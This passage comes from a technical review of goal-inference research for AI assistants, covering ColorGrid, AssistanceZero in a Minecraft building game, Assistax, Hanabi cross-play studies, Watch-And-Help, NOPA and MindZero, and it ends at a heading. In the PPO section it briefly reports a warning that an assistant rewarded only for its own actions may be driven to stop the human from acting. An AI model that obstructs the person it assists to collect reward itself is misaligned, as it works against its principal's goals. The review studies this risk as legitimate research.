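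The copying program also followed a leader controlled by A*, while the trained followers worked with the frozen one. This probably matters little, since the two leaders scored about the same. The number of runs matters more, because results in reinforcement learning can vary a lot with the random seed, which fixes the chance events in a run. The designers averaged the A* scores over 100 seeds but trained the followers with only one. The paper also plots the scores without giving their values or reporting a statistical test.

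Even so, the success of such a simple rule suggests that inferring the goal is easy but learning to do it is hard. The blocks the leader takes provide enough information, and a follower only has to remember one of three colours to use it. But a trained follower also has to learn how to reach a block, and that some blocks are worth taking despite the penalty. It could fail at any of these three things, none of which the copying program had to learn.

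Replacing the three zeros in the follower's input with the last colour the leader took would help separate the possible causes. If the follower then did well, it had been struggling to extract and remember the colour. If it still avoided every block, it was struggling to learn to collect under a penalty. The paper doesn't report this experiment, or how accurately the network predicted the goal colour when it wasn't told. That accuracy would have measured inference directly, separately from the follower's ability to act on it.

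### When both agents know the goal

The highest scores in *ColorGrid* come from an experiment with nothing to infer, because both agents knew the goal throughout. The payoff was +1 and −1, and the designers averaged the total reward over 128 steps across three seeds:

| Prediction task | Penalty for wrong blocks | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| yes | gradual | 48.8 |
| no | gradual | 32.8 |
| yes | full from the start | −0.7 |
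| no | full from the start | −1.0 |

With the full penalty from the start, the algorithm failed even for agents that knew the goal. They learned to avoid blocks, much as the uninformed follower did, so the follower's failure under the same payoff is not good evidence that it couldn't infer the goal.

The gradual penalty made by far the biggest difference. A random block is worth $(1-2c)/3$ points on average, where $c$ is the share of the full penalty in force, so collecting at random gains points early in training, breaks even at 7 million steps, and loses points after that. An agent that knows the goal can learn early on that only one colour earns points, and it still knows which colour that is when the penalty grows. An uninformed follower can do fairly well early on by taking every block. If it hasn't learned to watch the leader by the time random collecting stops gaining points, all it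 can do is avoid blocks.

The prediction task improved performance by 16 points when combined with the gradual penalty and by almost nothing without it. The name "prediction" is misleading because the input already contained the answer. The network received 43,264 numbers derived from the board and three that encoded the goal, and the task trained it to retain the information in those three. In a harder version with blocks on only 5 percent of the grid, informed agents trained without the task stopped collecting blocks once the penalty began to rise, while those trained with it recovered and collected the right colour. Doubling the weight to 0.4 reduced performance. Results were similar whether the three goal numbers entered the network early or late.

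It isn't clear how much of the 48.8 came from working together. The score is defined as the sum of both agents' rewards, but both agents receive the reward for every block, so the sum may count each block once or twice. If it counts each block once, the pair collected at least 49 in 128 steps, probably more than one agent could manage alone. If it counts each block twice, the net figure is about 24, or one every five steps, and a single competent agent could have collected them all while the other did nothing.

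### Attempts to rescue the uninformed follower

The designers saw that outcome happen. When one agent learned faster, it took the goal blocks near the other, and the slower agent ended up collecting none. The designers explain that the slower agent lost its opportunities to earn reward. If the reward is shared, though, the slower agent still received reward for every block its partner took, but that reward no longer had any link to its own behaviour.

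The designers say they chose IPPO to make each agent's reward depend on its own actions, which is hard to reconcile with a shared reward. If each agent was rewarded only for its own blocks, the two were partly competing and the task was not an assistance game.

Training against a frozen leader avoids part of this problem. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give a theoretical reason to prefer a steady partner. Their bound on how far a pair falls short includes the number of times the human's policy changes and the assistant's losses in keeping up. But a frozen leader also makes the test narrower, because a follower trained with only one leader may learn only that leader's habits.

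The penalty for coming too close was meant to keep both agents active in the asymmetric setting. In one configuration, each step within the limit subtracted 0.25 points, so four such steps cancelled out the reward for a goal block. The follower explored while incorrect blocks carried no penalty, but it stopped collecting blocks once that penalty began to rise. The paper describes the proximity penalty as applying to the follower in one place and to the leader in another. If it applied to the leader, the leader may have moved to get away from the follower, and its movements would then have revealed less about its goal colour.

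The most promising result came from a warm start. The designers trained both agents for 80 million steps with full knowledge of the goal, then hid the goal from the follower and continued training in the asymmetric setting. This follower scored better than one trained from scratch in every configuration they tried, though the paper gives no numbers. The advantage may not have come from inference, because a follower that already knows how to collect blocks and move around the board could do better without learning anything from the leader. The paper also lists the memory component only for uninformed followers. If the informed network had none, the first phase of training gave the follower no practice in remembering what the leader did.

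The designers added a reward for being near goal blocks to give the follower more frequent feedback, but the follower still did poorly when the penalty was harsh. They suspect that exploring was still punished too heavily. This makes sense, because an uninformed follower approaches two incorrect blocks for every goal block. If the bonus and the penalty for nearness are equally strong, a follower that gets more frequent feedback just learns sooner to avoid every block.

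The payoff experiment suggests that it might work better to hold the penalty at half its full size until the follower has learned to watch the leader, and only then raise it. Only the neutral payoff produced a follower that preferred the right colour, and half the full penalty gives an equivalent payoff, since +1 and −0.5 are in the same proportion as +2 and −1. The gradual penalty spends only 1.2 million of the 80 million steps between 40 and 60 percent of its full size. The paper reports no experiment that holds the penalty at half.

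### Is the switching what makes it hard?

To test how much the changing goal adds to the difficulty, the designers tried switch rates of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 per step. The reward hardly varied. They conclude that other factors, such as sparse rewards, also make the environment hard for IPPO.

The rates are a strange choice. Almost everything interesting happens between 0 and 0.25, where the experiment has no data. The table below shows how likely it is that a colour known to be the goal now will still be the goal in four steps, about the time it takes to reach a block:

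| Switch rate per step | Average life of a goal, in steps | Chance that the colour still counts after 4 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | 1.00 |
| 1/48 (default) | 48 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.34 |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 0.33 |

With payoffs of +1 and −1, where the break-even belief is 1/2, a sighting of the leader's choice is worth acting on for two steps at a rate of 0.25 and never at the two higher rates. Even the best possible follower could do almost nothing in these conditions. (If the rates refer to draws that can pick the same colour again, goals last six, three and two steps, and the chance for the first of these rises to 0.54.)

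The leader faces the same odds. It knows the current goal, but at a rate of 0.25, a block four steps away will more likely than not be the wrong colour by the time the leader reaches it. A competent pair's score should therefore fall steeply as the rate rises from 0 to 0.25. If it stayed flat, the most likely explanation is that the agents earned very little even when the goal never changed, and the effect of switching can't be measured from such a result. The paper doesn't report scores for this test, the number of seeds or the payoff, so this explanation can't be confirmed.

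The result at a rate of 0 would be the most informative. The designers expected a follower there to learn to take one fixed colour. If the same colour was the goal in every episode, the follower didn't need the leader, and a failure would again point to a general problem with learning to collect blocks. If each episode began with a new colour, the follower still had to infer the goal once per episode.

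The designers also suggest that the follower might learn approximately when the colour will switch. With a constant switch probability $p$, it can't. The chance that a goal which has already lasted $n$ steps will last another $m$ is

$$P(T > n+m \mid T > n) = \frac{(1-p)^{n+m}}{(1-p)^n} = (1-p)^m,$$

where $T$ is the life of the goal. The $n$ cancels out, so the age of a goal says nothing about when it will end. A follower can learn how often goals change, and at a rate of 0.75 it can learn that the present colour will probably be wrong in a moment, but it has no way to tell which of the other two will replace it. Only a flaw in the program, such as repeating the same random sequence in every episode, would make the timing predictable. The designers themselves contrast the frozen leader's random switching with a predictable schedule.

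### What "unsolved" means here

The designers call the environment unsolved by IPPO, but they don't define what would count as solving it. A reasonable minimum would be for the follower to beat the copying rule when both watch the same leader. By that standard the claim is correct for the followers they tested, but it covers only one algorithm with one basic network design and a fixed set of learning parameters. They describe the work as exploratory and say they chose to run many kinds of experiment instead of repeating a few with many seeds. That choice is understandable given the computing time involved. At the speed they report, 80 million steps take about 44 hours on one graphics card, so the twelve runs behind the table of informed agents would take about three weeks.

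Some simple changes to training might have altered the result. For example, PPO includes a bonus for keeping the choice of moves random, which slows the premature certainty that makes followers avoid all blocks. ColorGrid kept this bonus at 0.01 throughout.

They also left out Multi-Agent PPO (MAPPO), a common variant in which the value estimator, the part of the network that predicts future reward, can see every agent's information during training. They argue that the leader and the follower can't share networks, but MAPPO doesn't require shared networks. For example, in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot and its partner build something together, each with a private target. The baseline is two separate PPO policies, each with a value estimator that sees the partner's private target during training, though the policy never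 sees it.

The same arrangement would suit *ColorGrid*. A value estimator that knew the goal colour could predict how much the leader was about to earn, and training could subtract that prediction from the reward before evaluating the follower's move. The follower would still have to infer the colour. It might also still avoid blocks, since touching them would still lose points on average, but this is an obvious method to try before concluding that current algorithms can't solve the task.

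### Later work and possible extensions

No later paper seems to report a successful algorithm or any new results in this environment. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a different task also called ColorGrid, in which a single agent moves around a square with scrambled cell labels and has to find the cell that gives the highest reward. There is no leader or anyone else whose goal the agent could infer. The paper has a useful scoring method, dividing the agent's reward by that of an ideal agent that jumps straight to the best cell and stays there. The designers of the block-collecting ColorGrid mention a similar all-knowing agent in a footnote, which could even foresee where new blocks will appear, but they didn't build it.

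They propose several better learners. The simplest is to train the follower to imitate the copying rule first and then let it improve through reward. This would get it past the stage at which it learns to avoid blocks, though success would then partly reflect what the programmer put in. Another proposal is to credit the follower only with what it adds:

$$Q(a_R, s) = Q(a_H, a_R, s) - Q(a_H, s)$$

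The first term on the right is the expected reward given both agents' actions, and the second is the expected reward given only the leader's. If the leader takes a goal block while the follower takes an incorrect one, the shared reward for that step is zero, which hides the follower's mistake. Subtracting the leader's point leaves the follower with −1. Another suggested approach is to infer the leader's reward function explicitly during the task.

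In a similar task in *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025), a leader knows a sequence of objectives, and a follower uses Bayesian inference to work out the next one from the leader's actions, then plans its own moves separately. Testing a follower built this way on the coloured blocks would show how much inference can improve on copying, because the follower could use the leader's movements before the leader reached a block.

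*Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) leaves more to learning but divides it into two stages. The first stage uses recorded behaviour, without goal labels, to learn how to pursue each of several goals. In the second, PPO learns only which goal to pursue, and one version also learns to predict the teammate's actions. On the coloured grid, the first stage could teach a follower to collect one colour and avoid the others, so PPO would choose among three colours instead of four directions. That would address the problem that even the informed agents had, though nobody appears to have tried it there.

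The designers also propose changes to the environment itself, including mazes, uneven numbers of blocks in each colour, and rewards that vary at random around an average for each colour. With uneven numbers, the average reward for collecting blocks indiscriminately would depend on the current goal. If half the blocks were red and the rewards were +1 and −1, a random block would be worth zero on average while red was the goal and less than zero otherwise. A follower could then score differently under different goals without inferring any of them.

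The paper's most ambitious proposal is to have several leaders with different goals. A single shared reward would then no longer describe what everyone wants. If one leader wants red and another wants blue, a red block gives the first +1 and the second −1. A follower that adds up their rewards gains nothing from red or blue and loses two points for each green block. It would do best by taking nothing or any mix of red and blue, so inferring both goals perfectly wouldn't tell it which leader to help.

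*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies a version of this conflict in a grid with a user and a bystander, who may have different goals and receive separate rewards. The assistant works for the user and can freeze the bystander.

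## Simulated humans and real ones in a Minecraft building game

The leader in *ColorGrid* was a program that, once frozen, followed the same policy in every game. A follower could learn to help that program and still be no use to a person. Most tests of goal inference have this problem because a program plays the human. An assistant that learns by trial and error needs millions of steps of practice, far more than volunteers could provide. The assistant's score is evidence about helping people only if the program acts as people do.

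Laidlaw and colleagues built eight simulated humans to investigate how much the choice of simulated human matters. They trained an assistant with each and tested one of those assistants with real people.

### A blueprint that only the human can see

Their environment, the Minecraft Building Assistance Game, is a simplified version of Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things out of cubes. The world is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and each of its 1,100 locations holds one of ten block types, including air. At each step, a player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. There are more than 20,000 possible actions across all locations and block types, but players can reach only nearby blocks, and most actions are invalid at any given moment.

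The goal is a house, taken from an earlier project in which people built whatever house they liked. Only the human sees the blueprint. There are about $10^{400}$ possible goals, so the assistant can't keep a list of them like the cooking robot's list of 30 recipes. But houses have regular features such as walls and roofs, so a few blocks can reveal a lot about the rest. The test houses differ from the training houses, so an assistant can't succeed by memorising blueprints. Each episode has one house and lasts up to 1,500 steps.

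The reward depends on the *edit distance* $d(s, \theta)$, the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the current world $s$ into the house $\theta$. If $s'$ is the world after both players have acted, the reward is

$$R = d(s, \theta) - d(s', \theta).$$

A correct placement or removal earns one point and an incorrect one loses a point. (The published formula has the two terms the other way round, which would reward mistakes, but the accompanying description matches this version.)

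The assistant sees the blocks, both players' positions, and which player last placed or broke a block at each location, but not the reward. Much of the evidence about the goal therefore stays in view, unlike the blocks that the leader takes in *ColorGrid*.

### Why PPO built almost nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained assistants with PPO, alongside a simulated human that had learned by imitating people. They then ran each pair on 1,000 episodes with test houses. The table counts only the human's place and break actions:

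| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| … and rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| … and with extra training in placing the right block | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

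An agent that trained alone with PPO and could see the blueprint completed 99 percent of the house within ten minutes, so the failure here came from not knowing the goal rather than from difficulty with building. The failure in *ColorGrid* is harder to diagnose because even agents that knew the goal stopped collecting blocks under the full penalty.

Early in training, most placements and removals are wrong, so the assistant learns to leave the blocks alone, as the *ColorGrid* follower did under the harsh payoff. The shared reward also varies with the human's actions, which makes it hard for the algorithm to detect the assistant's own contribution. Even a sensible guess about a hidden house sometimes loses a point.

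Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions removes some of this noise, but it also means the assistant is no longer training for the goal it shares with the human. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that an assistant rewarded this way may have an incentive to stop the human from acting, so that it can place the blocks itself. The best PPO result came from an assistant trained with this reward.

They also tried the remedy from *ColorGrid*, adding the extra task of predicting the goal to the best PPO assistant, but the share of the house it built fell from 7.2 to 2.8 percent. Apparently, a network can learn something about the goal and still not learn to act on it.

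### Predicting the house, then planning

AssistanceZero separates these two jobs. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with a search through possible future moves. AlphaZero's search needs to know what each move leads to and how much it is worth. An assistant can't work out either without knowing the human's next action and the goal, so AssistanceZero learns to predict both. Its network has four outputs, or *heads*:

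- a policy head, which suggests actions for the assistant;
- a value head, which estimates future reward;
- a goal head, which gives the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house;
- a human-action head, which predicts what the human will do next.

The goal head stores the assistant's belief as ten probabilities for each of 1,100 locations, or 11,000 numbers, because no computer could store a probability for each of $10^{400}$ houses. These separate probabilities can't capture how blocks go together, for example that a wall is either three or four blocks high along its whole length. They are still enough to calculate the expected reward for placing a block, which depends only on what belongs at that location. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the goal head gives a location a 70 percent chance of being a plank and a 30 percent chance of being air. Placing a plank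 there is then worth 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4 points on average. Placing a plank breaks even when its probability is 1/2, as in the coloured grid with payoffs of +1 and −1.

To choose an action, AssistanceZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out possible futures in simulation. It starts with an assistant action that looks promising or that it has rarely tried, and draws a likely human action from the human-action head. It then works out what the world would look like and estimates the reward by averaging over the possible houses:

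$$\hat{R} = \sum_{\theta} R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\, \hat{p}(\theta \mid h')$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the goal head's prediction and $h'$ is the history including the two imagined actions. The search continues until it reaches a situation it hasn't visited before, where the value head estimates the remaining reward. The search then uses the result to update its estimates for the actions that led there. During training, it repeats this process 100 times before each move.

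The history $h'$ matters because the human's imagined action is evidence about the house. The assistant can't see the blueprint, so its own action adds no evidence. In this game, each player's action contributes a separate part of the reward, so AssistanceZero can estimate the reward from its own action using the belief it held before the human moved. On average, this gives the same result with less random variation.

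The goal head trains on the true blueprints, which are available because the designers set the goals. It tended to fit the most recent houses too closely, so Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from its earlier predictions. In a smaller test, the assistant built 25 percent of the house with the penalty and 18 percent without it, though the margins of error were wide.

In the same test, an assistant without memory built nothing useful. But PPO did slightly better without memory, perhaps because it had never learned to use the evidence memory would preserve. Removing the search after training made no difference (the assistant's share was 27.3 percent), because the policy head had already learned to choose good actions without looking ahead.

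The 27 percent may include digging foundations, so it does not directly measure goal inference. But the comparison with PPO is fair in one important respect, because both methods learned from the same simulated human and kinds of house.

### Eight simulated builders

That simulated human was one of eight. Two learned purely from reward, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. Three, including the one used above, learned by imitation. For these, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 episodes. In half, the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. One model learned from the solo recordings, another from the assisted ones and a third from both. The last three simulated humans used piKL, which starts from the moves an imitation model predicts are likely and searches among them for ones that help finish the house.

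The table compares the reward-trained models with the two that used all the recordings:

| Builder | Prediction error | House completed after 5 min | After 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation and search (piKL) | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The prediction error is the *cross-entropy*, the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the action a person actually took. The column shows this error for people building alone. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the piKL model typically gave the person's action a probability of about 14 percent, and the PPO model about one in 200,000.

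The reward-trained builders are much faster than people and take very different actions. The imitation models predict people's actions well but build too slowly. One small mistake can put them in a situation that isn't in the recordings, where they are more likely to make another. Adding search largely fixes this with only a small loss of accuracy. The builders with search closely match human speed, partly as a result of tuning. The researchers tried three values of a setting that controls how closely the search follows the imitation model, and the builders completed 60, 44 or 36 percent of the house in five minutes. The researchers chose the middle value partly because it matched people's speed.

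They then trained an AssistanceZero assistant with each of the eight builders and tested each assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with the piKL builders did best, and those trained with the two reward-trained builders did worst. This is as expected from the Bayesian formula for beliefs, since an assistant trained with near-perfect builders will probably read too much into a misplaced block. *ColorGrid*'s frozen leader also learned purely from reward, so followers trained with it may have a similar weakness.

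The test favours assistants trained with imitation-based partners, because six of its eight builders had learned from the same 18 recordings. The piKL builders' search also assumes that the assistant will do nothing, so they don't plan their actions to show the assistant what they want. Any teaching in their behaviour must come from the recordings.

### Trying the assistant with people

For the study with real people, Laidlaw and colleagues chose the assistant trained with the piKL builder that used all the recordings. They compared it with an assistant trained roughly the way companies train language models. This second assistant first learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 simulated episodes, without seeing the blueprints. It was then fine-tuned to imitate the experienced helper in the recordings.

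Sixteen people took part, and each had a different test house. They built it once for practice and then four more times: alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with an expert human player. The order varied between participants, and nobody told them which assistant they were working with. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone, although the researchers used a one-sided test, which makes significance easier to reach.

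The two AI assistants had ranked in the same order when tested with the simulated human. AssistanceZero built 26 percent of the house and reduced the simulated human's actions from 245 to 179, while the fine-tuned assistant built 3 percent and reduced them only to 241. This agreement is encouraging, but the difference was so large that even a crude simulation might have ranked the two correctly. The result doesn't show that the simulation could rank assistants of similar quality. The fine-tuned assistant also had only nine episodes of expert help to imitate, so its poor performance may be weak evidence about fine-tuning with more data.

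Participants worked from a blueprint the researchers gave them. They hesitated, made mistakes and built in their own ways, but they had little reason to change their minds about the house. The study therefore can't show how often people change their minds when the goal is their own.

### Corrections and changes of mind

Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. In one example, the assistant builds the walls too high, the human breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant removes the others. It revises its belief about many locations after a single human action, which is good evidence that it infers the goal. But the goal hasn't changed, because the human always wanted lower walls, and everything the assistant had learned about the rest of the house is still valid.

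Suppose instead that someone builds a wall four blocks high, as planned, then decides it should be three and breaks a block off the top. In training, the planned house never changed during an episode, so an assistant trained on those episodes could explain this only as a mistake, either in placing the block or in breaking it. It might remove the rest of the top row or put the block back. Even if it guessed right about the wall, it would have no reason to revise its guess about the roof, although someone who wants lower walls may also want a different roof.

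The game could test this if the designers replaced the blueprint partway through an episode. They would need to calculate both distances in the reward from the same blueprint. Otherwise, if the new house was 40 actions further from the current building than the old one, the pair would lose 40 points at the switch whatever the assistant did. A useful second blueprint would keep part of the first house, so that the assistant had to undo only what no longer belonged. The goal head's predictions would show when the assistant began to expect the new blocks.

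### Assistax and unfamiliar partners

Another approach is to train the simulated human together with the assistant. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2026) does this for five care tasks: scratching an itch, brushing teeth, feeding, washing an arm and lifting a weak arm. A robot arm and a simulated patient share a reward, and the patient can help by raising an arm or moving towards the spoon. The simulation includes tremors, weak joints and limited movement.

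Training two agents together can give them habits that work only with each other, as in Woodward and colleagues' fruit-collecting game. When Hinckeldey and colleagues mixed robots and simulated patients from different pairs, some combinations worked badly. In the toothbrushing task, one patient did well only with the robot it had trained with. To test whether a robot can cope without such habits, the researchers trained 630 patients for each task and discarded the robots that had trained with them. Training on this scale is practical because a typical run of 40 million steps takes about 20 minutes on one graphics card, compared with about 22 hours at the speed reported for *ColorGrid*.

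For the main test, the researchers trained a new robot with just five patients and tried it with the other 625. To make this hard, they chose the five who cared most about the robot's speed. The robot did significantly worse with the unfamiliar patients. Almost all of the loss came from the part of the reward that depends on how the patient likes the task done, so the robot could still do the basic job. The gap was much smaller when the robot trained with more patients, or with patients chosen at random.

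The robot had trouble acting on a new person's preferences, but it didn't have to infer them. Both agents received the preferences as seven numbers in their input, covering how hard and how fast the robot should move and how much the patient disliked repeated contact. Removing those numbers from the robot's input would hide the preferences, but the task would then test inference only if the patient's movements revealed them. In most tasks, the patient controls three joints in one arm, or just its head when the robot is feeding it or brushing its teeth, so it may not be able to show that it wants a lighter touch. The study had no human participants.

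### Do rankings against programs hold with people?

Working with a new partner is called *ad hoc teamwork*, or *zero-shot coordination* when the agent must do so without adapting. Researchers usually measure it by *cross-play*, an agent's average score with programs it didn't train with. Assistants that rank highly in cross-play may not work best with people.

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, checked this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see each other's cards but not their own. Each of 241 people played four games with one program and four with another, then rated each as a teammate. Excluding a program that played at random, the programs' scores when paired with unrelated programs had almost no correlation with these ratings (0.05). The two programs that scored best in those pairings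 received low ratings. People reacted badly to moves that looked obviously wrong, such as playing a card when the program already had enough information to tell that it couldn't be used.

This is a reason to be cautious about cross-play, but the ratings measured what people thought of their teammates, not how much those teammates helped. The score that a person and a program achieved together correlated only 0.20 with the rating. People also differ in what they like, which limits how well any measure can predict individual ratings, and the best measure reached a correlation of 0.33.

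Cross-play scores also depend on which programs the agent meets. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, split the controls of a simulated lunar lander, giving one partner the main engine and the other the side thrusters. They trained agents for the main engine with four kinds of partner. One kind had human-like reaction delays and limits on what it could perceive. The scores below are all with partners the agents hadn't met, apart from one exception in the last row's group:

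| Partners in training | Score with new partners of the same kind | Score with the other three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Slowed and perceptually limited | 203.4 | 266.6 |
| A population that trained against one another | 277.9 | 242.9 |
| Copies saved at different stages of training | 280.1 | 232.6 |
| A partner that learned alongside the agent | 242.7 | 222.7 |

The agent trained with slowed partners comes last in the first column of scores and first in the second. Neither ranking is reliable, because the slowed partners were the hardest for every agent, and each row has a different mix of partners. When Simmons and colleagues compared two agents at a time, using only the kinds of partners that neither agent had trained with, the first three were statistically indistinguishable.

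The slowed agents behaved more like people than ordinary trained agents did. In a pilot, 20 people flying alone pressed the side-thruster controls about once a second, compared with 1.6 times for the slowed agents and 6.1 for the ordinary ones. But across 22 features of play, the slowed agents were still about 3.5 times as far from people as two random halves of the human group were from each other. Simmons and colleagues say researchers have rarely tested directly whether cross-play rankings predict results with people, and they plan to test this with 100 participants.

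The answer may depend on which people take part. In the Hanabi experiments in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), AI agents, including one that used a form of piKL, tended to be better partners than human experts for non-experts, but human experts were clearly better partners for other experts. The groups were small, but if the pattern is real, no ranking based on a single simulated human could hold for everyone.

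Simulated humans still make tests cheaper and easier to repeat. For the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues trained simulated Hanabi partners on many human games. They host these partners on a controlled system instead of releasing them, which makes it harder for developers to train an agent with the same partners used to test it. Language models can also simulate people. A case study in *LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (2025) found broadly similar results with simulated and real users. However, *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) cites evidence that simulated users can give inaccurate estimates of how often people succeed at a task.

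Some researchers test their agents with real people. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), participants played with three agents, each of which had only a limited view of the game. They rated coordination at 5.0 with the agent that predicts its partner's intention, and at 3.7 and 3.3 with the other two. This suggests predicting intentions can help with real partners, though the agents may also have differed in other ways.

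*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) comes closer to testing how an agent responds to change. In one experiment, a simulated partner's policy, or way of playing, changed halfway through the episode. In another, people recruited online each played with the paper's agent and two others, but the experimenters did not introduce a sudden change. However, an agent could adapt to a partner's new way of playing without being able to recognise that a person now wants something else.

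## Household tasks and language-model assistants

A wrong guess about the goal can take more work to undo in a home than on a grid of coloured blocks, because a helper who brings the wrong thing may have to carry it back. A home also offers more evidence of the goal, since someone setting a table opens particular cupboards and takes out certain things. An early test in simulated homes gave the assistant all of this evidence before it had to help.

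### Watching first, helping later

*Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2021) splits its test into two stages. First the assistant, Bob, watches a simulated person, Alice, carry out a household task from start to finish. Then Bob joins Alice in a different apartment and helps her achieve the same goal in as few steps as possible.

A goal is a list of things that should be true at the end, with a number for each. For example, "ON(plate, dinnertable): 2" means that there should be two plates on the dinner table, and any plates will do. A goal has two to eight items of this kind, drawn from 30 types. The main measure of help is the *speed-up*:

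$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{L_{\text{alone}}}{L_{\text{together}}} - 1,$$

where $L_{\text{alone}}$ is the number of steps Alice needs by herself and $L_{\text{together}}$ the number she needs with Bob. If she takes 100 steps alone and 80 with Bob, the speed-up is 0.25, or 25 percent. A negative value means that Bob slowed her down.

Bob was good at inferring goals. When each goal belonged to a single activity, such as washing dishes, 85 percent of the items he listed were correct, and he found 96 percent of the items in Alice's goal. Random guessing would score 8 and 9 percent. But a model that saw only the end of the demonstration scored 79 and 75 percent, so an assistant can infer much of the goal from the finished table without using how Alice set the table. When a goal combined two activities, Bob's scores fell to 68 and 64 percent.

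This design can't test adaptation within an episode. Bob sees a complete demonstration before he starts to help, so he never has to act on partial evidence, and Alice's goal is the same in both stages. If her goal changed in the second apartment, the assistants that Puig and colleagues tested could not detect it, because they infer the goal only from the demonstration.

When the researchers gave Bob a random goal, he frequently undid Alice's work, and the two came into conflict in 40 percent of episodes. If Alice keeps putting back what Bob has moved, he has strong evidence that his guess about her goal is wrong. Puig and colleagues concluded that an assistant should be able to revise its guess while it helps.

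They also asked people to rate how realistic Alice's behaviour was, and the ratings did not differ significantly from those for behaviour that humans had created. This somewhat supports using a program in place of a person, though a program's behaviour can look realistic without revealing its goals the way a person's would.

### Watching and helping at once

*NOPA* removed the demonstration, so in its test, Online Watch-And-Help, the assistant has to start helping while it is still working out what the person wants. Of the 661 possible goals, 630 are ways of filling a dishwasher or a fridge. Another 12 are ways of setting a table for one, two or three people, with one of two kinds of glass, in one of two places.

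The assistant keeps 20 guesses, each made up of a goal and a plan for the person's next 15 steps. It drops each guess whose plan doesn't include what the person actually does. When no guesses are left, or the 15 steps are up, a neural network proposes 20 new ones. The assistant then looks for a small task that is likely to be needed and would save the person time. For instance, if it is sure that the person needs the plates but not that they go on the table, it hands them to the person. If it has picked up a fork that turns out not to be needed, it puts the fork back.

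An assistant that was given the goal achieved a speed-up of 1.29, which would cut a 100-step task to about 44 steps. NOPA did worse than this, but it did best among the assistants that were not given the goal. In a trial with ten people, the assistants ranked in the same order as they had with a simulated person.

NOPA's formal model allows the goal to change, but the goal stays the same throughout each episode. If it did change, dropping failed guesses would help, but the network that proposes new guesses might not. That network compares the home's current state with its starting state, so forks already laid out for an abandoned dinner would still count as evidence for dinner. Ghose and colleagues' cooking robot deals with this problem by selecting which past actions still count as evidence.

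In other household tests, the assistant must also infer what the person is able to do. In *Smart Help* (2024), the person's goals change, and the helper must judge what they can manage alone. In *Constrained Human-AI Cooperation* (2024), the person may use a wheelchair or be unable to reach high places, and the helper must infer both the intention and the limitation by following the person around. Such limitations make goal switches harder to recognise, because someone who walks up to a high shelf and then turns away may have changed their mind, or may still want what is on it but be unable to reach it.

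### Rewarding a model for explaining behaviour

NOPA needs a planner to predict what the person would do under each guess about their goal. In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to list likely goals directly from a record of someone's behaviour. Unlike the extra prediction task in *ColorGrid*, this training doesn't require anyone to record the person's actual goals.

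During training, the model sees the states $s_{1:t}$ and the person's actions $a_{1:t}$ up to time $t$. It writes down $N$ possible goals $m_i$, with probabilities $q_i$ that add up to 1. A separate evaluator estimates how likely the actions would be under each goal and how plausible the goal is in itself. The model's reward is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i \log\big[P(a_{1:t} \mid m_i, s_{1:t})\,P(m_i)\big] - \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i \log q_i.$$

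The first sum is high when the model assigns high probability to goals that explain what the person did. The second part is the entropy of the list, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over several goals.

Together, the parts of the reward push the model towards the answer that Bayes' rule would give. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the product in square brackets is 0.08 for setting the table and 0.02 for preparing a meal. Bayes' rule then gives probabilities of 80 and 20 percent. Answering with those probabilities gives a reward of −2.30, the highest possible for that list, while complete certainty about the table and an even split each give −2.53. Without the entropy part, the model would get the highest reward by always being certain.

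The model receives no reward for helping, and a separate planner turns the model's list of goals into actions. The model therefore avoids the *ColorGrid* follower's problem of having to learn from the same reward both to watch the leader and to collect blocks.

The method still depends on a good model of human behaviour, but that model is now part of the evaluator. In the grid task, the evaluator uses a planner, probably similar to the one that controls the simulated human. In the household task, the evaluator is a language model almost sixty times the size of the most successful model it trains. This evaluator also has to give implausible goals, such as putting an apple in the dishwasher, a low score. Otherwise, the trained model could earn a high reward by guessing every object in the kitchen, since almost anything the person picked up would then fit.

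### What MindZero achieved

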